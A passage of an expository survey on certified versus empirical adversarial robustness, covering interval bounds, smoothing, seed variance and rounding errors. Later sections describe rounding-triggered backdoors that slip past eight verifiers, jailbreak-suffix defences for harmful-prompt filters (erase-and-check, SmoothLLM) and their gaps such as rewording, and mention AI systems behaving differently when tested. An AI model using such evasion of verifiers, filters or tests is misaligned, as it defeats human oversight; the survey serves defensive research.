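The two kinds of training also reduce accuracy on unaltered images by different amounts. According to Bunzel, the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench are on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The drop is much larger for the small CNN7, whose clean accuracy is about 91% after ordinary training, 73.55% after adversarial training and 53.69% with AD-CERT.

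Published ImageNet results can't be compared this way because they use different perturbation sets. The best accuracy under AutoAttack that Bunzel lists is 62.12% at a maximum-norm radius of 4/255, for a network with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. The best certificates on full-size images use the Euclidean norm. Diffusion denoising certified 71.1% accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, but this guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only a third of 1/255. CC-Dist certified 14.12% accuracy at a maximum-norm radius of 1/255, with a clean accuracy of 28.62%, on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

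The gap between certified and empirical accuracy can be meaningless when the two are measured in different norms. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy at Euclidean radii together with accuracy under maximum-norm attacks, and attributes the distance between the curves to conservative certificates. Some of that distance must come from the different perturbation sets. On ImageNet, the paper's certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 2.0 rose from 5.4% to 24.8% when the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 0.50. At both noise levels, that radius exceeds the limit of 3.8σ for standard smoothing with 100,000 samples, so both results must depend on some further argument or on vastly more samples.

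### Whether the attacks are too weak

Nobody has a useful certificate for the top networks on RobustBench, so in principle their true robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and their measured accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of some networks. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

MeanSparse, an operation that researchers add to a network after adversarial training, seemed to raise the top network's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaces the operation's gradient with a usable one, much like the attack Athalye and colleagues used, reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. A second MeanSparse network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. The ImageNet network with 62.12% also uses MeanSparse, so its figure may be a few points too high. The accuracy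 of another defence, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% on adversarial examples made for the network it was built on.

Plain adversarial training has held up much better. Adding another strong attack, MultiTargeted, lowered the accuracy of eleven networks on the list by at most 0.13 points. Even a seven-point fall would leave the top network about 30 points ahead of AD-CERT, so weak attacks probably explain little of the gap. But this is an inference from failed attacks, and the list also includes defences with accuracies of 0.28% and 0.00%.

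A certificate can settle such a comparison. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Melis and colleagues certified an accuracy of 93.98% for the AD-CERT student, while its adversarially trained teacher had an accuracy of 93.83% under attack. The first figure is a lower bound on the student's robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound on the teacher's, so the student is certainly more robust on these test images, by at least 0.15 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher has higher accuracy under attack, but nobody has proved that it is more robust.

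### The convex relaxation barrier

Loose proofs are the obvious explanation for undecided images. Faster computers and better-tuned slopes help only up to a point, because a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately can't do better than the triangle relaxation. In 2019, Salman's group called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They solved the triangle relaxation exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but this closed little of the gap between earlier proofs and PGD attack results.

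In the earlier example with two cancelling units, the margin is $0.4-a_1+a_2$, and $a_1$ always equals $a_2$ in the real network. The triangles don't enforce this equality. At $x=0$, for example, they also allow $a_1=0.5$ and $a_2=0$. A relaxation that covers both units together can include the equation $a_1=a_2$, which proves the exact margin of 0.4. But the number of inequalities needed can grow exponentially with the number of units covered together.

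The barrier helps explain why verifiers prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks. It can explain only indirectly why AD-CERT does worse than its teacher under attack, since that comparison involves no proof. Researchers train networks to be certifiable only because verifiers fail on the others, and this training lowers accuracy. If a verifier could decide every image for RobustBench's top network, and no attack did better than the known ones, certified accuracy would be 73.71% without any certified training. Much of the difference between networks is therefore due to the weakness of verifiers.

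### What interval bounds can represent

Since most certified training relies on interval bounds, one suspicion is that networks with tight interval bounds can't represent a good classifier. The two-unit network with margin $1.5-|x|$ seems to support this, because its interval bound on the margin was −0.5 when the true minimum was 0.5. However, another network computes the same margin for every $x$ between −1 and 1:

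$$m(x)=0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big)$$

Interval arithmetic still allows both inner units to equal 1 at once, so its lower bound on the outer ReLU's input is −1. The outer ReLU maps −1 to 0, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.5, which is exact. Adding one unit therefore makes the same function certifiable.

This doesn't work for every perturbation set. If $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the true minimum is 1, but the interval bound is still 0.5. Baader's group proved in 2020 that for every continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as we like and has nearly exact interval bounds on every box. Mirman's group later proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true claim about those points that interval arithmetic can't prove. The theorems are compatible because, for a network of Baader's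 kind, the unprovable claims are those that hold by only a tiny margin.

Intervals therefore don't rule out an accurate certifiable classifier, but the first theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network is small or that gradient descent can find it. SortNet's lead of 4.55 points over AD-CERT at 8/255 suggests that ReLU networks trained with interval bounds still fall short of the best that certified methods can achieve.

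### The cost of making a network easy to verify

Certified training pushes a network towards weights that keep its bounds tight, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. Comparing AD-CERT with its teacher tests this fairly directly, because both have the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the student loses 19.86 points of clean accuracy and 5.30 points of accuracy under attack. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, it loses only 0.22 and 0.42 points, so the constraint evidently reduces accuracy only slightly when the task is easy.

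Dvijotham and colleagues couldn't obtain a useful bound for any adversarially trained convolutional network. They succeeded only with smaller, fully connected networks and an added penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and even then the bounds were weaker at every time limit than those for their own method.

Robustness and tight bounds can improve together. De Palma and colleagues compared networks after several kinds of adversarial training and found that the interval loss was smaller when the training attack took more steps. They attribute this to stronger attacks making the network closer to linear around each image. But the networks were still very far from certifiable, with interval losses of around 100,000 or more, compared with 2.3 for random guessing among ten classes.

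### Network size and training data

Adversarial training works better with larger networks. RobustBench lists one method with three sizes of network, each trained with the same 100 million generated images. Accuracy under attack rises from 58.50% for the smallest, an 18-layer residual network, to 63.38% and 66.10% for wider and deeper ones.

Certified training with interval bounds has not benefited from larger networks in the same way, and most work still uses the seven-layer CNN7. De Palma and colleagues could not apply plain interval training directly to an 18-layer residual network because the interval loss was enormous from the start. Widening one of the 2026 contest networks lowered its certified accuracy at 2/255, although more timeouts may explain the drop. LipNeXt did benefit from size, so the difficulty may come more from interval bounds than from certification in general.

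Extra data also greatly improves adversarial training. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model. With real images alone, its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85%. With nine generated images for every real one, this rose to 73.77%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, which probably exaggerates the gain. But on RobustBench, another method scored 57.09% without extra data and 67.73% with 20 million generated images, although the network trained with generated images was slightly smaller.

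Training time also contributes. After 2,000 passes over the data, the large transformer reached 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.31% for the base transformer. Training the large one for 10,000 passes raised its accuracy to 74.97%. These runs used a cluster of specialised processors, so computing budgets probably explain part of the difference between empirical and certified records.

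Certified methods have gained less from generated images than empirical methods have. The largest improvement that Altstidl's group reported was 3.95 points, according to a survey in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by 3.1 points. These results use different norms, radii and networks from the empirical ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Certified methods plausibly gain less because extra data mainly prevents overfitting. A large adversarially trained network can memorise its training images, whereas a certifiable network has trouble fitting them.

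### Random seeds and small improvements

Chance differences between training runs matter when progress comes in steps of less than a point. The standard deviation of 28.9 points in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* comes from ten small residual networks, which Minh Le and Phuong Cao tested on the same 100 digits at a radius of 0.007. They repeated the experiment on detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars and found a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points.

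Le and Cao also collected the largest improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness. These ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that most such improvements are unconvincing because they are smaller than the variation between seeds.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The networks in the experiment had ordinary training, while the eleven papers are about methods designed for certification. Le and Cao also chose radii at which certified accuracy was falling steeply. On MNIST, the average dropped by almost 60 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a small difference in robustness between two networks produces a large difference in certified accuracy. On the Mars photographs, the standard deviation of 11.8 points came from the worst of six radii, and at the other five it was between 4.9 and 6.3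 points. The significance test used only the worst radius, which makes its result (p = 0.046, against an improvement of 8.5 points) look stronger than it is.

Certified training seems to be much more stable. Melis and colleagues report two sets of results for AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 with the same main settings. Certified accuracy was 65.08% and 65.20% at 2/255, and 35.84% and 35.60% at 8/255. Two results are too few to estimate a standard deviation, but these differences are far smaller than 28.9 points.

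Differences between runs are still large enough to cast doubt on the smallest claimed improvements. AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.32 points at 8/255. If certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt2$, or about 0.35 points, which is more than the lead. With $n$ runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is $0.25\sqrt{2/n}$, so the lead would reach two standard errors only with about five runs of each. Variation of this size would not cast doubt on the nine-point improvement over plain interval training at 2/255.

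Choosing the seed with the highest certified accuracy is not a reliable solution. Le and Cao split their 100 test images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so a network that was easy to certify on one half was also easy to certify on the other. On the Mars photographs the correlation was as low as 0.311, perhaps partly because 50 images is a small sample. A certificate for a particular image is valid whatever the seed, but high certified accuracy on one test set may not carry over to new images.

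### Certified training as a defence against attacks

The losses used in certified training can also improve accuracy under attack, even when nobody intends to certify the network. De Palma and colleagues studied this for adversarial training with one-step attacks. This is much faster than training with PGD but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero while it still withstands the one-step attack.

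A one-step attack relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction of the gradient. Let δ be the fraction of the full step taken, and suppose the loss along that direction is $4\delta(1-\delta)$. It rises to 1 halfway and returns to 0 at the end. The one-step attack takes the full step, where the loss is 0, while PGD can stop near the middle, where the loss is close to 1. Training on the one-step attack therefore rewards the network for a loss that rises and falls in this way. The interval loss is an upper bound over the whole range, so it is at least 1 here, and adding it to the objective penalises this shape.

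Starting the attack from a noisy image prevents catastrophic overfitting at small radii, but at larger ones researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear. De Palma and colleagues found that Exp-IBP also prevents catastrophic overfitting when tuned for accuracy under attack. In some settings, Exp-IBP with one-step attacks matched or beat five-step PGD training. Its relative performance improved with shallower networks and longer training. For large radii on CIFAR-10, even plain interval training did better under attack than ten-step PGD training.

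Computing interval bounds slows each training step, and one-step attacks are used mainly for their speed. De Palma and colleagues therefore also introduced ForwAbs, a substitute for the interval loss that needs only one evaluation of the network. It prevented catastrophic overfitting and improved robustness with much less extra computation than the interval loss.

These results fit the 2018 comparison, in which the small certifiable network did slightly better under attack than an adversarially trained network of the same size. They don't carry over to the large networks at the top of RobustBench, which are trained with multi-step attacks and huge amounts of generated data. De Palma and colleagues report gains over multi-step training in only some of their settings, and present their work as evidence of the approach's potential and its limits.

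## What a valid certificate does not cover

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable near one photograph, foggy or clear, but not that the prediction is correct. Certified accuracy measured on clear photographs may fall sharply on foggy ones.

### Certificates on corrupted images

Sun, Mehra and colleagues measured this fall for randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021). They certified classifiers on 15 kinds of corrupted image, sorted roughly by frequency. High-frequency corruptions, such as random noise and JPEG compression, change fine detail, while low-frequency ones, such as fog, frost and brightness changes, alter large areas together. The table gives the average certified radius for classifiers trained on noisy images. This average falls when a classifier makes more mistakes or when its certificates shrink.

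| Dataset | Unaltered images | High-frequency corruptions | Mid-frequency corruptions | Low-frequency corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

On ImageNet, the average radius under low-frequency corruptions was about a quarter of its value on unaltered images. Networks built for empirical robustness stayed accurate on all three groups of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so those images were still recognisable.

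Sun and colleagues attribute poor robustness to fog to the Gaussian noise used in training. In natural photographs, the strength of a pattern falls roughly as $1/f^2$ with its frequency $f$, so a pattern at frequency 16 is about 256 times weaker than one at frequency 1. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so relative to the image it changes mostly fine detail, and a network trained on it learns little about fog.

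One remedy, FourierMix, alters training images at all frequencies and penalises inconsistent predictions on the altered copies. It raised the average certified radius on corrupted images from 0.363 to 0.460 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.256 to 0.397 for ImageNet. Most of this gain seems to come from the penalty, because ordinary noise training with a simpler consistency penalty reached 0.439 and 0.395.

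More varied training data may also help. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images from several sources and tested them on a source not used in training. Both empirical and certified robustness carried over to the new source, and the extent depended little on how similar it looked to the training sources.

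Certificates are least informative when a classifier relies on a cue that stops predicting the label. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) tested smoothing on coloured digits whose colour predicts the label in the training data but not the test data. Accuracy and average radius fell sharply. A classifier that relies on colour can still have a large certified radius around a wrong answer, because a small perturbation barely changes a digit's overall colour.

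### Certification as a sign of correctness

In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), Franco, Lorenz and colleagues asked whether certified predictions are more likely to be correct. They trained small networks on ten classes of German road signs. One network misclassified 7.3% of the test images. At a maximum-norm radius of about 0.003, less than one brightness step, its predictions were certified and correct for about 75% of the test images, and certified but wrong for 1%. A system that acted only on certified predictions would therefore be wrong about 1.3% of the time it acted, but it would not act on roughly a quarter of the images.

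Under distribution shift, the certified radius becomes a less reliable warning of mistakes, even as mistakes become more common. Franco and colleagues measured how often a correctly classified image has a larger certified radius than a misclassified one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For an adversarially trained network, the score was 87.7% on unaltered images, 82.4% on blurred ones, 77.2% after rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 54.4% when the images were scaled down to as little as a tenth of their size. The network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 38.6% over the same four tests.

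Inputs unlike anything in the training data can be easier to certify. A ReLU network is linear far enough out along any straight line from the origin, so its margin normally grows in proportion to the distance. Franco and colleagues prove that almost every input can be certified once it is scaled up enough, and the certified radius grows with the scale.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so real images can't move arbitrarily far out, but a similar problem appeared in practice. Even after one road-sign network had extra training to make it less confident on unrelated images, ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs usually had larger certified radii than road signs. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar images separated the two groups almost perfectly. Certified radii did better on handwritten digits, and for one network they were slightly better than every standard method at picking out Japanese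 characters. Franco and colleagues recommend using a separate detector alongside the verifier.

### Whether robustness in a norm helps under natural shift

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that robustness to small worst-case changes implies some robustness to random noise. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of the 3,072 pixel values has a length of about 55σ, but typically moves the image only about σ towards the boundary. Random noise therefore needs a length of around 28 before it often changes the prediction. Unlike this noise, fog shifts many pixels together, and a norm that treats all directions alike is a poor guide to its effect.

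*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested networks on real photographs and found that training on more data helped, but methods designed to improve robustness, including adversarial training, gave little or no improvement on the natural shifts available at the time. On a dataset built from video frames, adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than their clean accuracy would predict, but ordinary networks were still more accurate overall.

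*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. Results on corrupted digits are more mixed. Certified training helped with images reduced to edges, as described earlier, but Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training did better on stripes.

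Adversarial robustness can change with the data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that a shift that preserves an image's meaning, such as a change in lighting, can greatly alter the robustness of an adversarially trained network. Retraining on the shifted data didn't always restore the original robustness.

A more direct approach is to train on the expected changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this with generative models of natural variation, and reports accuracy gains of up to 20–30 percentage points over adversarially robust classifiers under difficult natural conditions. The generative models also worked on new datasets without retraining. However, these gains were measured empirically and come with no certificate.

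### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, and computing $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0. Changing the order to $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the precision and on the order of addition, which vary with the hardware, the software and the number of images processed at once.

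Murray tested whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough to remain valid despite rounding errors in the network. The certifier had a machine-checked proof of correctness and used exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from the network's rounding. The search started at a test image, crossed the decision boundary, and then repeatedly halved the remaining distance until it found a certified input extremely close to one that the network classified differently.

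It found such pairs for all three networks tested. The radii were between $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ in float32, far too small to matter in practice. In float16, which rounds more coarsely, they were between $4\times10^{-4}$ and $9\times10^{-3}$. At the radii people use for these networks, 0.14 to 0.3, a search over ordinary images in float32 found no false certificates.

An attacker who supplies the weights can exploit rounding to produce false certificates. Murray added one million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost completely cancel, and neither affects the Lipschitz constant. But neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the small differences that determine the class are mostly lost to rounding. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the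 certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false at the standard radius of 0.3. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this problem. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead adds a separate term to the check:

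$$m(x) > L\varepsilon + D$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in exact arithmetic, and $D$ bounds the rounding error at every input within ε of $x$. The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches found. The table gives its certified accuracy for float32 networks. The last column uses extra measurements from a more precise run of the network to tighten $D$.

| Dataset and Euclidean radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
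|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because its images have many values and its radius is small, which makes the rounding term about as large as $L\varepsilon$. The method certifies nothing in float16, because a single operation can have a relative error of 1/2,048, and in the worst case the errors in a sum of 3,072 products could exceed the true result.

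Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs of the deployed program. They constructed a more serious attack, in which the network detects the computer it is running on. One of their detectors is a unit that adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number, then subtracts that number. In this order, the result is 512. If the large number is added first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The attacker connects this unit to a backdoor that changes the network's predictions when the result is 0.

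Researchers built several backdoors into a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. Whether a backdoor was active depended on how the network was run, and accuracy fell to 0.11% when one was. One backdoor was active on a graphics card when the program processed images one at a time, but not when it processed ten at once. Another depended on whether the network ran in 32-bit or 64-bit precision.

All eight verifiers tested caught the easiest backdoor but missed the one that depends on precision, so they certified a network that would misclassify almost everything in the other format. They also all missed the 512-ones detector, though it never activated in the eight environments tested.

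The 2025 work does not fully fix the problem. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound if the verifier follows the exact order, precision and rounding rules of the deployed program, which must therefore always perform its operations in the same order. If the order can vary, a verifier would need to find the order with the worst result, which they suspect is NP-hard. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound. A worst-case error term like Murray's avoids searching through the orders, because standard bounds on the error of a sum hold for any order of addition. But Murray leaves specialised hardware and combined operations to future work, and the proofs cover the method, not the Python program that implements it.

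According to Murray, most current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume exact arithmetic, so their certificates do not account for rounding. Rounding is probably a minor risk for a company that trains its own network and runs it in float32 or float64. But it is a serious risk for a company that buys a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a certificate to rule out hidden behaviour.

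### The case that certificates don't yet provide security

Suppose the data haven't shifted and the arithmetic is exact. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness still doesn't imply security, and might even reduce it. Their argument has five main premises:

1. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.
2. An adversarial example can have a certificate too. Without the true label, a user can't tell from the certificate whether an input is genuine or altered.
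3. Attackers don't have to respect the certified perturbation set. They can use a different norm, or rotate the image.
4. Certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows where searching for an adversarial example is pointless.
5. Words such as "guarantee" lead users to expect more protection than they get, and perhaps to neglect other security measures.

Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the system receives the altered image $x'$ with a certified radius of at least ε. The original image $x$ then lies inside the certified region around $x'$, so the network gives both images the same class. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place, but it proves that any attack within this limit did not change the predicted class. A certified adversarial example must therefore lie further from its correctly classified original than its certified radius.

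A system that acts only on such certificates therefore has a bounded error rate. If the network misclassifies 10% of unaltered images, the system will act on a wrong answer for at most 10% of all inputs, whatever an attacker does within the perturbation budget. The attacker could still make the system decline to act on many inputs that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate works against an attacker known to stay within the budget, so the most important premise is that the attacker will do so. Nobody can force a real attacker to stay within a Euclidean ball. Certificates for several kinds of change would help, but some attacks will always fall outside the changes they cover. A certificate is more useful when the attacker is physically limited, for example by a sensor that accepts only a certain range of signals.

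Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the attacker knows. Someone with the network's weights can compute the certificates, so keeping them secret, as Cullen and colleagues recommend, mainly helps against attackers who can only send queries. The fifth premise is about how people behave, and the evidence for it is indirect. Cullen and colleagues point to a similar problem in differential privacy, a mathematical form of privacy protection, where a formal guarantee can end up being used as advertising.

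Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree that a certificate can improve security, but think false confidence may outweigh the benefit. Their proposals include testing certificates on realistic tasks, comparing how much computing different methods need, and building shared, carefully audited software. These proposals are reasonable even if certificates do more good than harm.

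### Guarantees for language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, so an attacker adds, removes or replaces whole tokens instead of slightly changing pixel values. Certificates for text need perturbation sets defined by these edits.

In 2023, a group led by Aounon Kumar introduced erase-and-check, a method that protects a filter for harmful prompts. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing one to 20 tokens from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of those versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter recognises that prompt as harmful, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through.

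With Llama 2 as the filter, the group first reported that the method provably caught 93% of harmful prompts against suffixes of this length and correctly accepted 94% of safe ones. More checks mean more false alarms. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a safe prompt, it would reject 19% of safe prompts after 21 checks. The number of checks also rises quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, reaching 166,751 for a 100-token prompt with up to three insertions. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request in different words, and it applies to the filter's decision, not to the output of the language model it protects.

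Smoothing can also work on text, by deleting tokens at random and taking a vote. Suppose each token is deleted with probability 0.9, and a classifier gives the correct answer on 95% of the shortened versions. An attacker now inserts $r$ tokens. With probability $0.9^r$ all of them are deleted, and the classifier then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The correct answer therefore keeps at least

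$$0.9^r\times0.95$$

of the vote. This is above one half for up to six inserted tokens. The difficulty is that the classifier has to work with about a tenth of the text, which suits some tasks much better than others. In 2023, Zhuoqun Huang's group applied a more general version, which also covers deletions and replacements, to a program that detects malicious software. They reported a certified accuracy of 91% against changes to as many as 128 bytes.

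SmoothLLM, another method from 2023, randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. If an attack has 100 characters, fails once five of them change, and each character changes with probability 10%, the attack fails on a single copy about 98% of the time. The assumption is based on known attacks, and the guarantee does not cover a new attack that still works after that many changes.

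Statistical certificates estimate how often a model fails on prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 independent prompts, its failure rate on that distribution is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Researchers have used similar bounds to certify how often language models give biased answers or answer questions correctly. The method works for a model of any size because it needs only the answers and a reliable way to judge them. But the guarantee covers only the stated distribution. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and a model that gives one harmful answer per thousand prompts would still meet the bound.

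A change in ordinary use can also invalidate a statistical guarantee. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, including one tested on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. When the share of requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%, precision (the share of answered requests handled correctly) fell to 75.3%. Adjusting for the exact new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Changes to the correct answers were harder to handle. When they affected 5% of cases, recalibrating with newly labelled data restored precision to 91.3% only by roughly halving the share of requests answered. When they affected 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering.

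### The dispute over formal guarantees for advanced AI

None of these methods proves that a general-purpose AI system will behave safely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that such guarantees are worth pursuing. It proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The proof could bound the probability of harm rather than rule out harm entirely.

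Supporters argue that testing can't rule out rare failures, especially in a system that might behave differently when tested. They also think AI could do much of the work, since people can check a proof without trusting the system that found it. In a small example from Murray, AI tools helped develop the proofs about rounding. Nobody needed to verify the language models themselves, because the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs and Murray examined the definitions, assumptions and main statements.

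Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), reply that a proof applies only to a mathematical description of the physical world. For instance, predicting whether a new molecule will harm people would require a far more accurate model of the human body than anyone has, and detailed measurements of the body's current state. Image classifiers already have a simpler version of this problem, since a learned generator may leave out the kind of snow that causes an accident. The backdoors built by Szász and colleagues suggest that the model of the world would also have to describe the computer running the system, down to the order in which it adds numbers.

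Writing the specification is just as difficult. "No pixel changes by more than 8 steps" is easy to state precisely, while "the assistant does no serious harm" is not. Supporters answer that a specification doesn't have to cover all harm to be useful. A proof that a program has no memory errors, or that a controller never exceeds a certain voltage, rules out one kind of failure. Critics can accept this and still doubt that combining many such proofs would give a guarantee about a system that acts freely in the world.

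Supporters also suggest monitoring the system and switching to a safer fallback when events contradict the world model. This would make errors in the model less dangerous, but only if the monitor detects them in time. In *Available Guardrails*, when the correct answers changed in 2.5% of cases, monitoring detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. A slow monitor may be acceptable for a virtual assistant, whose mistakes people can usually correct, but it would be much less useful for an AI system whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.
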